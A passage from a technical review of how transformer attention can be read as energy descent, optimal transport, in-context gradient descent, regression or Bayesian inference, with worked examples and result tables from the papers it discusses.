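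The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all possible originals, each weighted by its probability given the noisy token. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² and all clean tokens have the same length, an original x has a weight proportional to exp(x·x̃/σ²), where x̃ is the noisy token. Averaging over the clean tokens X_1, …, X_L in the prompt gives the estimate

Σ_t X_t exp(X_t·x̃/σ²) / Σ_t exp(X_t·x̃/σ²)

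This is softmax attention with β = 1/σ² and values equal to keys. Smart and colleagues proved that it converges to the best possible guess as the number of clean tokens grows. It is also exactly one gradient step on a Hopfield-type energy, with the clean tokens as the stored patterns and the noisy token as the starting state.

They then trained one-layer models from random weights, using 16-dimensional tokens and 500 clean tokens per prompt. The models came close to the lowest possible error on data from flat subspaces, spheres and clusters. The trained matrices were nearly multiples of the identity, so the tie between keys and values emerged from training instead of being imposed. The multiples didn't always match the theory. On the cluster task, the learned β was about 5.1, while the formula gives 10 if the clusters are treated as single points. The model could still do well because the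 error barely changed across a range of combinations of the two scales.

Repeating the step can make the estimate worse. The best estimate depends on the noisy token the state started from, and after enough steps the state may retain almost no information about that token. In the table above, every query ended at 0.987 regardless of where it began.

This is good evidence about trained weights, but it supports the energy-descent account more than the memory account, because the model does best when it doesn't retrieve any stored token. The model also has only one layer, one head and no residual connection, and its task was chosen so that attention could solve it. When Smart and colleagues transformed all the tokens by a common matrix, the trained weights were no longer multiples of the identity and had a structure that depended on that matrix. Whether several layers can perform several useful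 steps remains open.

### What softmax optimizes whatever the weights

Two other accounts describe attention as the solution to an optimization problem. Both use the sum of exponentials found in the Hopfield energy, but they differ in what they optimize.

Litman (2025), in *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport*, keeps the query and the keys fixed and optimizes the attention weights. Optimal transport is the problem of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest total cost. Here one unit of weight leaves the query and spreads over the keys, and sending it to a key costs less the higher that key's score. The problem is one-sided because nothing fixes how much each key must receive. Cost alone would send everything to the best key, so the objective also rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread. The weights maximize

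Σ_j p_j s_j − Σ_j p_j log p_j

where s_j is the score of key j, already divided by √d, and the p_j are non-negative and sum to one. In the example, putting all the weight on the first token gives 1.386, and equal weights give 1.792. The attention weights 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 give ln 7, or 1.946, and no other choice reaches this.

Litman proves that softmax gives the unique solution for any finite query and keys, and acknowledges that the underlying fact is a classic result of statistical mechanics. The proof applies equally to an untrained head with random matrices, and it doesn't cover the values, which don't appear in the objective. Replacing the entropy with another measure of spread yields other attention functions, including ones that give some tokens zero weight. The result therefore explains the form of softmax but takes the learned scores as given.

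Ren, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Transformers as Intrinsic Optimizers*, because in their account the token itself moves. They model the token as a particle z attached by springs to the other tokens h_i, each transformed by a matrix W. Each spring's energy is half its squared length. The free energy, a quantity from thermodynamics, is the average spring energy minus temperature times entropy. When z is fixed, the weights that minimize the free energy are again given by a softmax, which is Litman's result in physical terms.

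Now let z move downhill. If z and all the vectors Wh_i have the same length, the spring energies depend only on dot products, and one gradient step of size η gives

z → z + η Σ_i a_i W h_i

This step has the form of attention with a residual connection, which the Hopfield update lacks. To match a real head, W must equal W_QᵀW_K, the matrix that determines the head's attention scores, and the matrix that produces the head's contribution must equal ηW. The step changes the length of z, so normalization has to restore it before the next step.

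The condition on the matrices is strong. The score between z and h_i is z·Wh_i, and moving z along Wh_i is the fastest way to raise it. A head that meets the condition therefore always moves a token in a direction that strengthens its existing attention. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that real value matrices don't have to meet the condition, and suggest that this freedom may let training find a better path. But without the condition, the update may lower the free energy, raise it or leave it unchanged.

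Unlike the statement about weights, this condition could be false for a given model, and anyone with the matrices can check by comparing them. Smart and colleagues cite Trockman and Kolter (2023), who observed that some heads in trained transformers have matrices that resemble multiples of the identity plus small random deviations. Such heads would nearly meet the condition if the two multiples had the same sign, but with opposite signs they would move the token toward higher energy.

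## Attention as a step of learning from the context

A language model that reads "cat: chat, dog: chien, horse:" will usually continue with "cheval". The examples show it the task, and its weights do not change. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. According to the learning account, attention layers do something equivalent to gradient descent on these examples while they process the prompt. In this account, a gradient step reduces the error of a small model that the layers fit to the examples, whereas in the energy account it moves a query toward stored patterns.

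### A gradient step written as attention

In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald and colleagues work this out for linear attention, which multiplies each value by its raw score instead of a softmax weight. Each token holds one example, an input x_i joined to its label y_i. The small model predicts Wx for an input x and starts from a matrix W_0. Its error on the N examples is

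L(W) = (1/2N) Σ_i ‖Wx_i − y_i‖²

A gradient step of size η changes W_0 by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σ_i (W_0x_i − y_i)x_iᵀ

and therefore changes the prediction for a new input x by

ΔWx = −(η/N) Σ_i (W_0x_i − y_i)(x_i·x)

The last line already has the form of linear attention. The dot product x_i·x can serve as the score between a key and a query, and the error W_0x_i − y_i can serve as the value. The following matrices produce them, where I is the identity matrix and each matrix has four blocks:

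| Matrix | Top blocks | Bottom blocks | Result for a token (x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_Q and W_K | I, 0 | 0, 0 | (x, 0) |
| W_V | 0, 0 | W_0, −I | (0, W_0x − y) |
| W_O | (η/N)I, 0 | 0, (η/N)I | (η/N)(x, y) |

The token for the new input has no label yet, so its label slot starts at −W_0x. The layer adds −ΔWx to it, and reversing the sign at the end gives (W_0 + ΔW)x, the prediction of the updated model. The layer uses the new token's query but leaves its key and value out of the sum.

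Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the starting weight is 0 and the step size is 0.2. The gradient is the average of (0 − 2) × 1 and (0 − 4) × 2, which is −5. The weight therefore moves from 0 to 1, and the model predicts 3 at x = 3. Attention gets there as follows:

| Example | Key | Value | Score with query 3 | Score × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −2 | 3 | −6 |
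| (2, 4) | 2 | −4 | 6 | −24 |

The products add up to −30. Multiplying by η/N, or 0.1, gives −3, and reversing the sign gives 3.

The right answer is 6, so one step covers half the distance. The same layer also reduces the examples' labels from 2 and 4 to 1 and 2, leaving only the part that the small model does not yet fit. A second layer of the same kind uses these remainders to raise the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25. The updated weight never appears in the network, because the layers change only the labels.

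If the starting weight is 0, one such layer also computes a kernel estimate without the Nadaraya–Watson denominator. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this but consider the kernel interpretation limited because it is based on a single layer. The learning account also explains what further layers add.

### What small models learned

So far, the claim is only that such weights are possible. To test whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression tasks. Each prompt contained ten examples of a new linear function of ten variables, and the layer had to predict the function's output for one more input.

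The trained layer and a gradient step of well-chosen size had the same error and made almost the same predictions. Both also got worse in similar ways on inputs outside the training range. The most direct evidence was that, after a simple rescaling, the trained weight matrices matched the constructed ones, and a layer using the average of the two sets of weights had the same error as either.

The match was looser in deeper models. Models with two or five linear layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, but matched a variant the paper calls GD++, which also transforms the inputs at every step. GD++ has extra parameters to tune, ten in the five-layer case, so a good fit is less surprising. With five layers, averaging the trained and constructed weights no longer gave a model with the same error.

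Softmax also prevented a single layer from matching a gradient step. When a score s is small, e^s is close to 1 + s, so softmax adds an unwanted constant to every score. A second head can subtract this constant, and models with two heads came closer to the construction.

The construction also assumes that each token already contains both an input and its label, which ordinary text does not provide. When von Oswald and colleagues gave inputs and labels as separate tokens, a two-layer model matched the error of one gradient descent step, not two. Its first layer appeared to copy each label into the token containing its input, much as the induction heads described later copy information between positions.

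### Why one step is the best a linear layer can do

*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves that a single linear attention layer has the lowest expected error when its weights carry out one step of gradient descent starting from zero. The proof assumes random linear tasks with noisy labels and inputs that vary equally in all directions.

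The best possible predictor for these tasks is ridge regression, a form of least squares that discourages large weights. Ridge regression requires inverting a matrix built from the examples. A single linear attention layer can only multiply and add, so it cannot compute the inverse, and its best approximation to ridge regression is a gradient step.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved a similar result for labels without noise. For n examples with d inputs each, they found that the best step size is n/(n + d + 1), or about 0.48 for ten examples with ten inputs each. The step is shorter when there are few examples, because they give less reliable information about the function. If the inputs vary more in some directions than in others, the best layer also rescales the gradient to compensate, which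 is called preconditioning.

For deeper models, Ahn and colleagues proved only that certain weights that carry out several gradient steps are critical points, where small changes to the weights have no first-order effect on the error. Training can stop at such a point, but the proof does not rule out other weights with lower error.

Mahankali and colleagues also replaced the linear target functions with nonlinear ones, such as random neural networks. The best layer still took a gradient step on a linear model. They attribute this to the layer's limited capacity, so a gradient step found in a trained layer may reflect what the layer can compute more than it reflects the task.

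### Softmax, depth and unfamiliar tasks

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax ≥ Linear*, extended the account to softmax attention and classification. They showed that with input vectors of length 1, a softmax layer can take one gradient step for a model that compares inputs through a Gaussian kernel. The step size varies with the context and shrinks when many examples lie near the query. Single-layer models trained on an artificial classification task behaved much like this construction.

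The algebra works because the variable step size absorbs the softmax denominator. Before the final conversion to probabilities, the result is a constant times the weighted average of labels that kernel regression computes. Close agreement with a trained layer therefore supports the learning-step and kernel-regression readings equally.

Small models can also learn other procedures. The 2026 paper *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* gives weights with which masked linear attention computes the least-squares answer directly rather than in steps. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) found cases in which a small trained transformer mainly used such a direct solution, with normalization doing the necessary division. The model also used some other mechanism to improve the fit.

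A model that had learned gradient descent should solve unfamiliar problems about as well as gradient descent does. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) tested this with a 12-layer transformer trained on problems with 20 equations and five unknowns. When the targets came from a different distribution, the transformer did much worse than gradient descent. Naim (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found a similar failure with polynomials. Models that were nearly perfect on familiar problems did far worse when the distribution of inputs or functions changed, even though the examples contained no noise and fully determined the function. Naim traced this partly to the final normalization, which limits how large the output can get, and partly to attention that concentrates on a few examples.

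These failures show that success on familiar regression tasks is poor evidence that a deeper model runs a general learning algorithm. They don't contradict the one-layer results, where the trained layer and gradient descent got worse together.

### Tests on pretrained language models

All the models above were trained only on prompts full of examples, whereas language models are trained on ordinary text. Shen and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, with what the gradient-descent account requires.

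Shen and colleagues first compared the share of zeros in the constructed matrices with the share of near-zero weights in LLaMA-7B. If inputs and labels each have length 4,096, like LLaMA-7B's token vectors, the constructed query and key matrices have 8,192 rows and columns. Only 4,096 of the 67 million entries in each are nonzero, so more than 99.99% are zero. The constructed value matrix would be about 75% zeros. The share of near-zero weights in LLaMA-7B was much lower.

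This test is weaker than it looks, because a model could carry out the construction with matrices that contain hardly any zeros. Von Oswald and colleagues note that their construction fixes only the product of the query and key matrices and the product of the value and output matrices. Rotating the entire residual stream would also replace most of the zeros with other numbers, and Elhage and colleagues showed that such a rotation leaves a model's behavior unchanged.

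Their objection about the output matrix is harder to answer. The matrix includes the factor η/N, so it would have to change with the number of examples, N, even though a trained model's weights are fixed. Softmax divides by a total that grows with the number of tokens, but the construction leaves softmax out.

Shen and colleagues also compared how sensitive in-context learning and gradient descent are to the order of examples. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples averages their gradients, so their order makes no difference. If in-context learning were exactly equivalent, reordering the examples in a prompt would make no difference either. The researchers gave LLaMA-7B eight labeled news articles in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. They varied far more than after fine-tuning (further training) on the same examples, even with training methods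 that process examples in small batches and so depend somewhat on order.

The result rules out exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent. It is weaker evidence against approximate equivalence. A causal mask stops information in later examples from reaching earlier ones, so a stack of masked layers that each take a gradient step can also depend on the order of the examples.

Finally, Shen and colleagues compared the ten most likely next tokens when the model saw examples in its prompt with the ten most likely after fine-tuning on those examples. The two lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On the news task, its accuracy was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512, which was comparable to in-context learning with only a few.

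Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognize the task from the examples and then draw on what it already knows. This fits the translation prompt, since the model must have learned the word "cheval" in training. A regression prompt is different because it contains a function the model has never seen.

In these comparisons, Shen and colleagues fine-tuned either the whole model or the value matrix of one layer. Von Oswald and colleagues had instead proposed a small model that exists only in the changing token vectors, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they could not search every part of the network for one. Their experiments are strong evidence that in-context learning differs from fine-tuning, but leave open whether some layers take gradient steps on a hidden model.

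### Untrained models as a baseline

Dai and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt change a language model's internal vectors much as fine-tuning does. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, using the same kind of model, with 1.3 billion weights, and a version with random weights. An untrained model cannot learn from its prompt, so any similarity it shows must have another cause.

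They used two measures, both based on cosine similarity. One compares the changes in the attention layers' outputs, and the other compares the changes in attention scores before softmax.

| Dataset | Outputs, trained | Outputs, untrained | Scores, trained | Scores, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| SST5 (sentiment) | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| MR (sentiment) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
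| Subj (sentiment) | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| CB (inference) | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The trained model was clearly ahead in outputs on only one dataset. It did better in scores, but the untrained model was slightly ahead on two of the five datasets. Dai and colleagues had also rescaled the vectors before comparing them, and Deutch and colleagues showed that this rescaling alone can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25.

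Deutch and colleagues also identified a reason to expect a mismatch. During fine-tuning, the gradient for each layer depends on all the layers after it, but when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. They designed a form of gradient descent with the same limit. The average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for scores, but remained low.

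More recent work has looked for a different kind of learning, the policy-gradient methods of reinforcement learning, which raise the probability of an answer according to its reward. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) studies prompts that contain a model's own earlier answers, each with a numerical score, and ask for a better one. Kaneko and Baldwin constructed weights that make attention add up the answers in proportion to their scores, then measured how scored answers affected five models from the Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families.

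Answers with higher scores gained more probability. The rank correlation between score and gain ranged from 0.49 to 0.71 on reading comprehension and from 0.52 to 0.74 on school mathematics. Shuffling the scores among the answers reduced the correlation to almost zero, so the models were using the scores and not just recognizing good answers. Attention weights also tended to be larger for answers with higher scores.

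Kaneko and Baldwin do not claim that pretrained models use their exact construction. A policy-gradient step would produce their correlations, but so would any mechanism that reads the scores and favors high ones, especially since the model is prompted for a higher-scoring answer.

### Context as a change to the feed-forward weights

*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker claim that holds for far more models. It shows that a context has the same effect on a token as a particular change to the weights of the feed-forward layer that follows.

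Let a be the output of the attention layer for a token without the context, and let a′ be its output with the context. The feed-forward layer starts by multiplying this output by a matrix W. To remove the context without changing the result, one needs a change ΔW for which (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. As long as a is not zero, the smallest such change is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²

The matrix ΔW has rank 1, which means it is a single column multiplied by a single row. For example, if all the quantities are single numbers, with W = 2, a = 1 and a′ = 3, then ΔW is 4. Without the context, the changed weight W + ΔW = 6 gives 6 × 1, which equals the 2 × 3 that the original weight gives with the context. If there is a residual connection, the layer's constant terms must also change.

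The theorem holds for random weights, for prompts without examples, and even when a recurrent network replaces attention, so it shows only that two formulas match.

Dherin and colleagues then add the context one token at a time and write the resulting series of weight changes as gradient descent. They acknowledge that this form is "an algebraic consequence" of adding up changes, because any such series can be written that way. For instance, moving a weight from 2 to 6 is a gradient step of size 1 on the loss −4W. They argue that the interesting part is the changes themselves, which measure how much each new token alters the attention output.

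Their evidence that these changes resemble learning comes from small transformers trained on linear regression, where the implicit changes and actual fine-tuning reduced the error at similar rates and pointed in similar directions. The required ΔW depends on the token being processed, so a context generally does not correspond to one updated model that could answer every question. In a one-layer regression model, however, Dherin and colleagues found that a single fixed change, fitted to as many as 100 queries, closely approximated the context's effect on new queries.

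### Regression as a recipe for sequence layers

Wang, Shi and Fox (2025), in *Test-time regression*, turn the view of attention as regression on keys and values into a recipe for designing layers. A layer fits a function m that maps each key to its value, and then applies this function to the query. The fit minimizes

½ Σ_i γ_i ‖v_i − m(k_i)‖²

where γ_i is the importance of token i. A designer has to choose these importances, the kind of function and the method for fitting it. Different choices lead to many of the layers in current use:

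| Layer | Importance of tokens | Function | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | Equal | Linear | One gradient step from zero |
| Gated linear attention, Mamba-2 | Falls with age | Linear | Exact solution with a shortcut |
| DeltaNet | Equal | Linear | One gradient step per token |
| Softmax attention with normalized queries and keys | Depends on similarity to the query | Constant | Exact solution |

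The shortcut ignores how the entries of the keys vary together, which avoids inverting a matrix. It also yields linear attention when applied to the exact solution with equal importances. If the keys are 1 and 2 and their values are 2 and 4, the exact linear solution divides 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 by 1² + 2², which gives a weight of 2 and the correct output of 6 for a query of 3. Linear attention skips the division, so its weight is 10 and its output is 30. Wang and colleagues use this omission to explain why linear attention can be unstable in training and why normalizing its output helps. DeltaNet instead corrects its current error at every token. With a step size of 0.2, it reaches a weight of 1.68 and an output of 5.04.

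Wang and colleagues fit a model to whatever keys and values the layer produces, while von Oswald and colleagues fit one to the examples in a prompt. The two regressions are the same only if the keys contain the examples' inputs and the values contain their labels. Otherwise, a layer can solve its own regression problem without learning the task in the prompt.

A layer designed for regression may not depend on a good fit. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) examined models whose layers contain a small network that learns to map keys to values as it processes the input. They reversed the sign of the learning updates, so that each step made the fit worse, and retrained the models from scratch. In a separate experiment, they applied the small network to the keys instead of the queries.

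| Version | Language model perplexity (lower is better) | View synthesis quality in dB (higher is better) | Image classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
| Reversed learning | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Reversing the learning step barely changed performance. Liu and colleagues explain this by proving that these layers are a form of linear attention with learned features. Reversing the step flips the sign of what the layer adds, but the learned value matrix can flip it back. On this view, the layer mixes information from different tokens, and the regression objective is only one way to describe the mixing.

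They also gave trained models extra learning steps, which improved the fit between keys and values but made the models worse at their tasks. That result is weaker evidence, because the rest of each network had adapted to the usual number of steps. Softmax attention has no separate learning step whose sign one could reverse, so the main experiment cannot be applied to it directly.

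## Attention as Bayesian inference

In the learning account, each step improves a single estimate. Bayesian inference instead gives a probability to each of several hypotheses. It starts with the prior, the probabilities before the evidence arrives. It multiplies each one by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true, and then divides the products by their sum so that they add up to one. The results are the new probabilities, called the posterior.

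Suppose a hidden number is either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and an instrument that adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 reads 0.5:

| Hidden number | Prior | Relative likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.882 | 0.441 | 0.731 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.162 | 0.269 |

The posterior mean is the average of the hypotheses weighted by their posterior probabilities, which is 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. The hidden number cannot be 0.462, but no other guess has a smaller expected squared error.

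Attention gives the same answer. If one token has a key and value of 1 and another has a key and value of −1, a query of 0.5 gives them scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which softmax turns into weights of 0.731 and 0.269.

### What one attention step needs

In the denoising task described earlier, the noisy token is the evidence, and the clean context tokens serve as the hypotheses, all equally probable. If the noise has variance σ², the posterior mean is a Gaussian kernel regression with bandwidth σ. A standard head computes it under these conditions:

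| Part of the layer | Condition |
|---|---|
| Query and key matrices | W_QᵀW_K/√d is the identity matrix divided by σ² |
| Value and output matrices | Their product is the identity matrix |
| Context tokens | All are clean and have the same length |
| Noisy token | It does not attend to itself, and no residual connection adds it to the result |

One-layer models trained on this task learned matrices close to these. Smart and colleagues note that the length condition is realistic because a common form of normalization makes all token vectors equally long, apart from a learned rescaling. They also show that if the clean tokens are scattered around a few centers, the best estimate adds a fixed share of the noisy token to an attention average over the centers. A residual connection could supply that share.

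The condition on the matrices is harder to meet in large models. In the original transformer, queries and keys have 64 entries while token vectors have 512, so W_QᵀW_K cannot be a multiple of the identity.

A looser version of the Bayesian reading holds for every head. Each hypothesis is that the query is a noisy copy of a particular key. In the kernel account, attention differed from Gaussian regression by an extra weight on each key that grew with the key's length. If these weights serve as the prior, the attention weights are exact posterior probabilities. In the three-token example, the prior is 0.535, 0.260 and 0.205, and the posterior is again 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. The same result holds for random matrices, so it shows only that the formulas match.

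Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, apply the same reading to training. They show that gradient descent raises a token's score when the token's value would reduce the error more than the current average does, and adjusts each value mostly to suit the queries that attend to it. This resembles expectation–maximization, a method that alternates between assigning data points to groups and updating the groups. They offer this as an interpretation and do not derive an objective that training would optimize in this way.

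### When every token is noisy

When the context tokens are clean, the model can use them directly as its prior. *Attention as In-Context Empirical Bayes* (Smart, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) adds noise of known variance σ² to every token and requires the model to recover all the original tokens. The model must now estimate the prior from the noisy tokens before using it, an approach statisticians call empirical Bayes.

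Their algorithm has two stages. In the first, each token z_i starts at its noisy value x̃_i, and every layer moves it part of the way toward an average of its neighbors:

z_i → (1 − η)z_i + η Σ_j a_ij z_j, with a_ij proportional to exp(−β‖z_i − z_j‖²/2)

Here η is the step size, and a larger β restricts the average to closer neighbors. Noise spreads the tokens out, as diffusion spreads ink in water. The average of a token's neighbors tends to lie on its more crowded side, so moving there reverses the spreading. Each layer removes roughly 2η/β of variance in every direction. Removing σ² therefore takes about

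L ≈ βσ²/2η

layers. With β = 20, σ² = 0.5 and η = 0.025, that is 200 layers.

In the second stage, the original noisy token returns as a query, and the refined tokens serve as keys and values:

x̂_i = Σ_j b_ij z_j, with b_ij proportional to exp(−‖x̃_i − z_j‖²/2σ²)

A Gaussian example shows why both stages matter. Suppose the clean tokens are numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. With unlimited tokens and a very narrow kernel in the first stage, a noisy token at 2 ends up as follows:

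| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Second stage only, using the noisy tokens as the prior | 1.33 |
| First stage only | 1.41 |
| Both stages | 1.00 |
| Best possible estimate | 1.00 |

The noisy tokens have variance 2, so using them as the prior makes large values seem too likely. The first stage shrinks every token by the same factor, which restores the group's variance to 1 but doesn't give the best estimate of any individual token.

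Smart and colleagues ran the algorithm with hand-set weights. On 5,000 tokens from a Gaussian distribution, the variance fell at the predicted rate only for intermediate values of β. When β was too large, tokens clumped together early, and when it was too small, each token averaged over distant ones and the noise faded slowly.

Another test used a mixture of two clusters, centered at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With more tokens and layers, the error approached the lowest possible level, and the gains leveled off near the predicted depth. Depth helped most when noise obscured which cluster a token came from. With a well-chosen β, the first stage alone could come close to the lowest possible error, but adding the second stage made the choice of β matter much less. The estimates could stay accurate even after the tokens had collapsed into small clusters, a process studied in the particle account, although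 too many layers eventually made the estimates worse.

A network does not need to use depth this way for the task. Smart and colleagues note that, as the number of tokens grows, a single step can also reach the best estimate if the network keeps narrowing the kernel and enlarges the resulting move to compensate.

Smart and colleagues prove a recovery theorem that is narrower than their experiments. Under the theorem, the two-stage estimate converges to the true posterior mean if the number of tokens goes to infinity first, then the radius of a cutoff that discards distant tokens, and finally β. The theorem doesn't give the error for a finite number of tokens or layers. It covers any prior that meets certain stability conditions, but they verify these conditions only for Gaussian priors. Attention is least needed for Gaussian priors, because the posterior mean is then a linear function of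 the noisy token.

The algorithm also differs from a standard transformer in having one head, a Gaussian kernel, the same weights in every layer, no feed-forward layers and a direct connection from the input to the last step. It also needs to be given the noise variance, σ², because the tokens alone may not reveal it. Numbers with variance 2 could be clean numbers of variance 1 with noise of variance 1, or clean numbers of variance 1.5 with noise of variance 0.5. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that trained transformers work this way, so their claim is only about what a transformer could compute with suitable weights.

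### Small models with a known right answer

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) trained small models to see what they would learn. The tasks were simple enough to compute the exact posterior but had far too many cases to memorize.

In the first task, each sequence follows a new one-to-one mapping among 20 symbols, out of about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible mappings. The model sees some input–output pairs and predicts the output for a new input. After five pairs, 15 outputs remain, each with probability 1/15.

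The second task uses a hidden Markov model, a process that moves among five hidden states and emits one of five visible symbols at each step. Each sequence has new probabilities for the moves and symbols, which are listed at its start. Computing the posterior over the hidden states involves updating the current probabilities to account for the possible moves, then reweighting each state by its probability of emitting the latest symbol. A third task is to recall which target appeared with a given cue.

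For the first two tasks, the researchers compared the entropy of the model's prediction with that of the exact answer. Entropy measures uncertainty, here in bits, and a fair coin flip has one bit. They compared transformers with three other networks. Mamba is a recurrent model that compresses the past into a fixed-size memory and lets each input control how that memory changes. The LSTM is an older recurrent network, and the third was a plain feed-forward network that received the whole context at once.

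| Model | Mapping, error in bits | Hidden Markov model, error in bits | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feed-forward | 1.85 | 0.40 | not reported |

Different distributions can have the same entropy, as a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance do, so Agarwal and colleagues also compared the transformers' full distributions with the exact posteriors. On both tasks, the model put less than 3% of the probability in the wrong place.

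The ranking of transformers and Mamba on the hidden Markov task is less certain. Another transformer of nearly the same size, with settings chosen for the task, had an error of 0.000075 bits, about 650 times smaller than the error of the transformer in the table. The gap between these two transformers is far larger than the gap between the two architectures.

This second transformer trained on sequences of 20 steps and had an error of only 0.029 bits at 50 steps. A version without attention in its top two layers had an error of just 0.0016 bits at 20 steps, but 1.79 bits at 50. The full model had evidently learned a procedure that also works on longer sequences, and it needed attention in the top two layers to do so.

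### From matching a posterior to a mechanism

The training objective explains much of this success. Agarwal and colleagues give the standard proof that a predictor trained to assign high probability to the correct answer scores best when its predictions match the exact posterior. The proof doesn't depend on the architecture, so any network that is flexible enough and trains well enough will end up close to the posterior.

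The table supports this. Mamba comes close to the posterior on both tasks without softmax attention, and the LSTM does so on the first. A close match therefore does not show that attention weights are posterior probabilities, or even that the model uses attention. The recall task is better evidence of something particular to attention, because the transformer easily looked up a stored item by its content, while Mamba was slower and the LSTM, as trained, could not do it.

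Agarwal and colleagues examined the transformers' internal vectors to find the mechanism. In the mapping task, removing a single head in the first layer did far more damage than removing any other. Queries aligned more closely with the keys of the remaining possible answers in deeper layers. Late in training, the attention outputs spread out along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the posterior, while the attention weights barely changed.

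They also report that the first layer's keys are nearly perpendicular to each other, as if each hypothesis had its own axis. In the mapping task, the keys' average absolute cosine similarity was 0.052, compared with the 0.082 they give for random 192-dimensional vectors. But the usual formula for random vectors, which they use in a later paper, gives about 0.058. By that standard, the keys are only slightly closer to perpendicular than random vectors are.

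Another measurement by Agarwal and colleagues is evidence against the view that attention does the inference. They trained linear probes, simple readouts of a model's internal vectors, to predict the exact entropy from the residual stream. The probes' predictions improved most across the feed-forward layers. They conclude that attention mainly gathers the relevant information and that the feed-forward layers do most of the numerical updating. If so, the network as a whole computes the posterior and the attention average is one part of that computation, whereas in the denoising model the average is itself the posterior mean.

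### Evidence from large language models

In *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), Agarwal, Dalal and Misra looked for similar patterns in pretrained models. Their prompts contained up to eight labeled words, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. To calculate the exact Bayesian answer, they treated every possible share of positive words as equally likely at first, then updated on the labels. They compared the uncertainty in this answer with the model's uncertainty, and with the positions of the last layer's vectors along the main direction in which they varied.

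| Model | Entropy error in bits | Correlation of main direction with exact uncertainty, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.23 | 0.79 |
| Phi-2 | 0.31 | about 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36 | about 0.65 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.44 | about 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.59 | 0.03 |

The errors are large, given that complete uncertainty between two labels is one bit. Four models still had a direction that tracked the exact uncertainty fairly well. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses its keys and values, had no such direction. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the compression, but they tested no other model that compresses its keys and values.

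More fundamentally, the exact answer used for comparison may not be the right one for a model that knows English. Such a model has good reason to consider what the new word means, while the calculation uses only the labels. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the words, the trend along the main direction mostly disappeared. They had expected this, reasoning that shuffled labels carry no evidence. But in their formula the posterior depends only on how many labels of each kind there are, and shuffling doesn't change those counts. The models were therefore responding to how words and labels fit together, which the formula leaves out.

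Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether Pythia-410M uses the direction that tracks its uncertainty, by removing that direction from the value vectors in five layers at once. The direction's correlation with the model's uncertainty fell from 0.27 to 0.07, but the model's agreement with the exact answer changed by less than 1%. They conclude that the direction reflects the inference but does not perform it. A researcher could therefore read the model's uncertainty from a direction that the model hardly uses.

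Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the model's prior. Suppose a model has seen the results of 50 patients in a trial and gives the next patient a 70% chance of recovery. If the order of patients carries no information, it should also give the 100th patient a 70% chance. Letting the model generate results for the patients in between should not change this on average, because generated results contain no new evidence. Statisticians call this requirement the martingale property.

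Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated it in some settings. Their predictions stayed steady over short invented sequences but drifted over longer ones. Their uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning predicts. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models, which are now several generations old, is not Bayesian.

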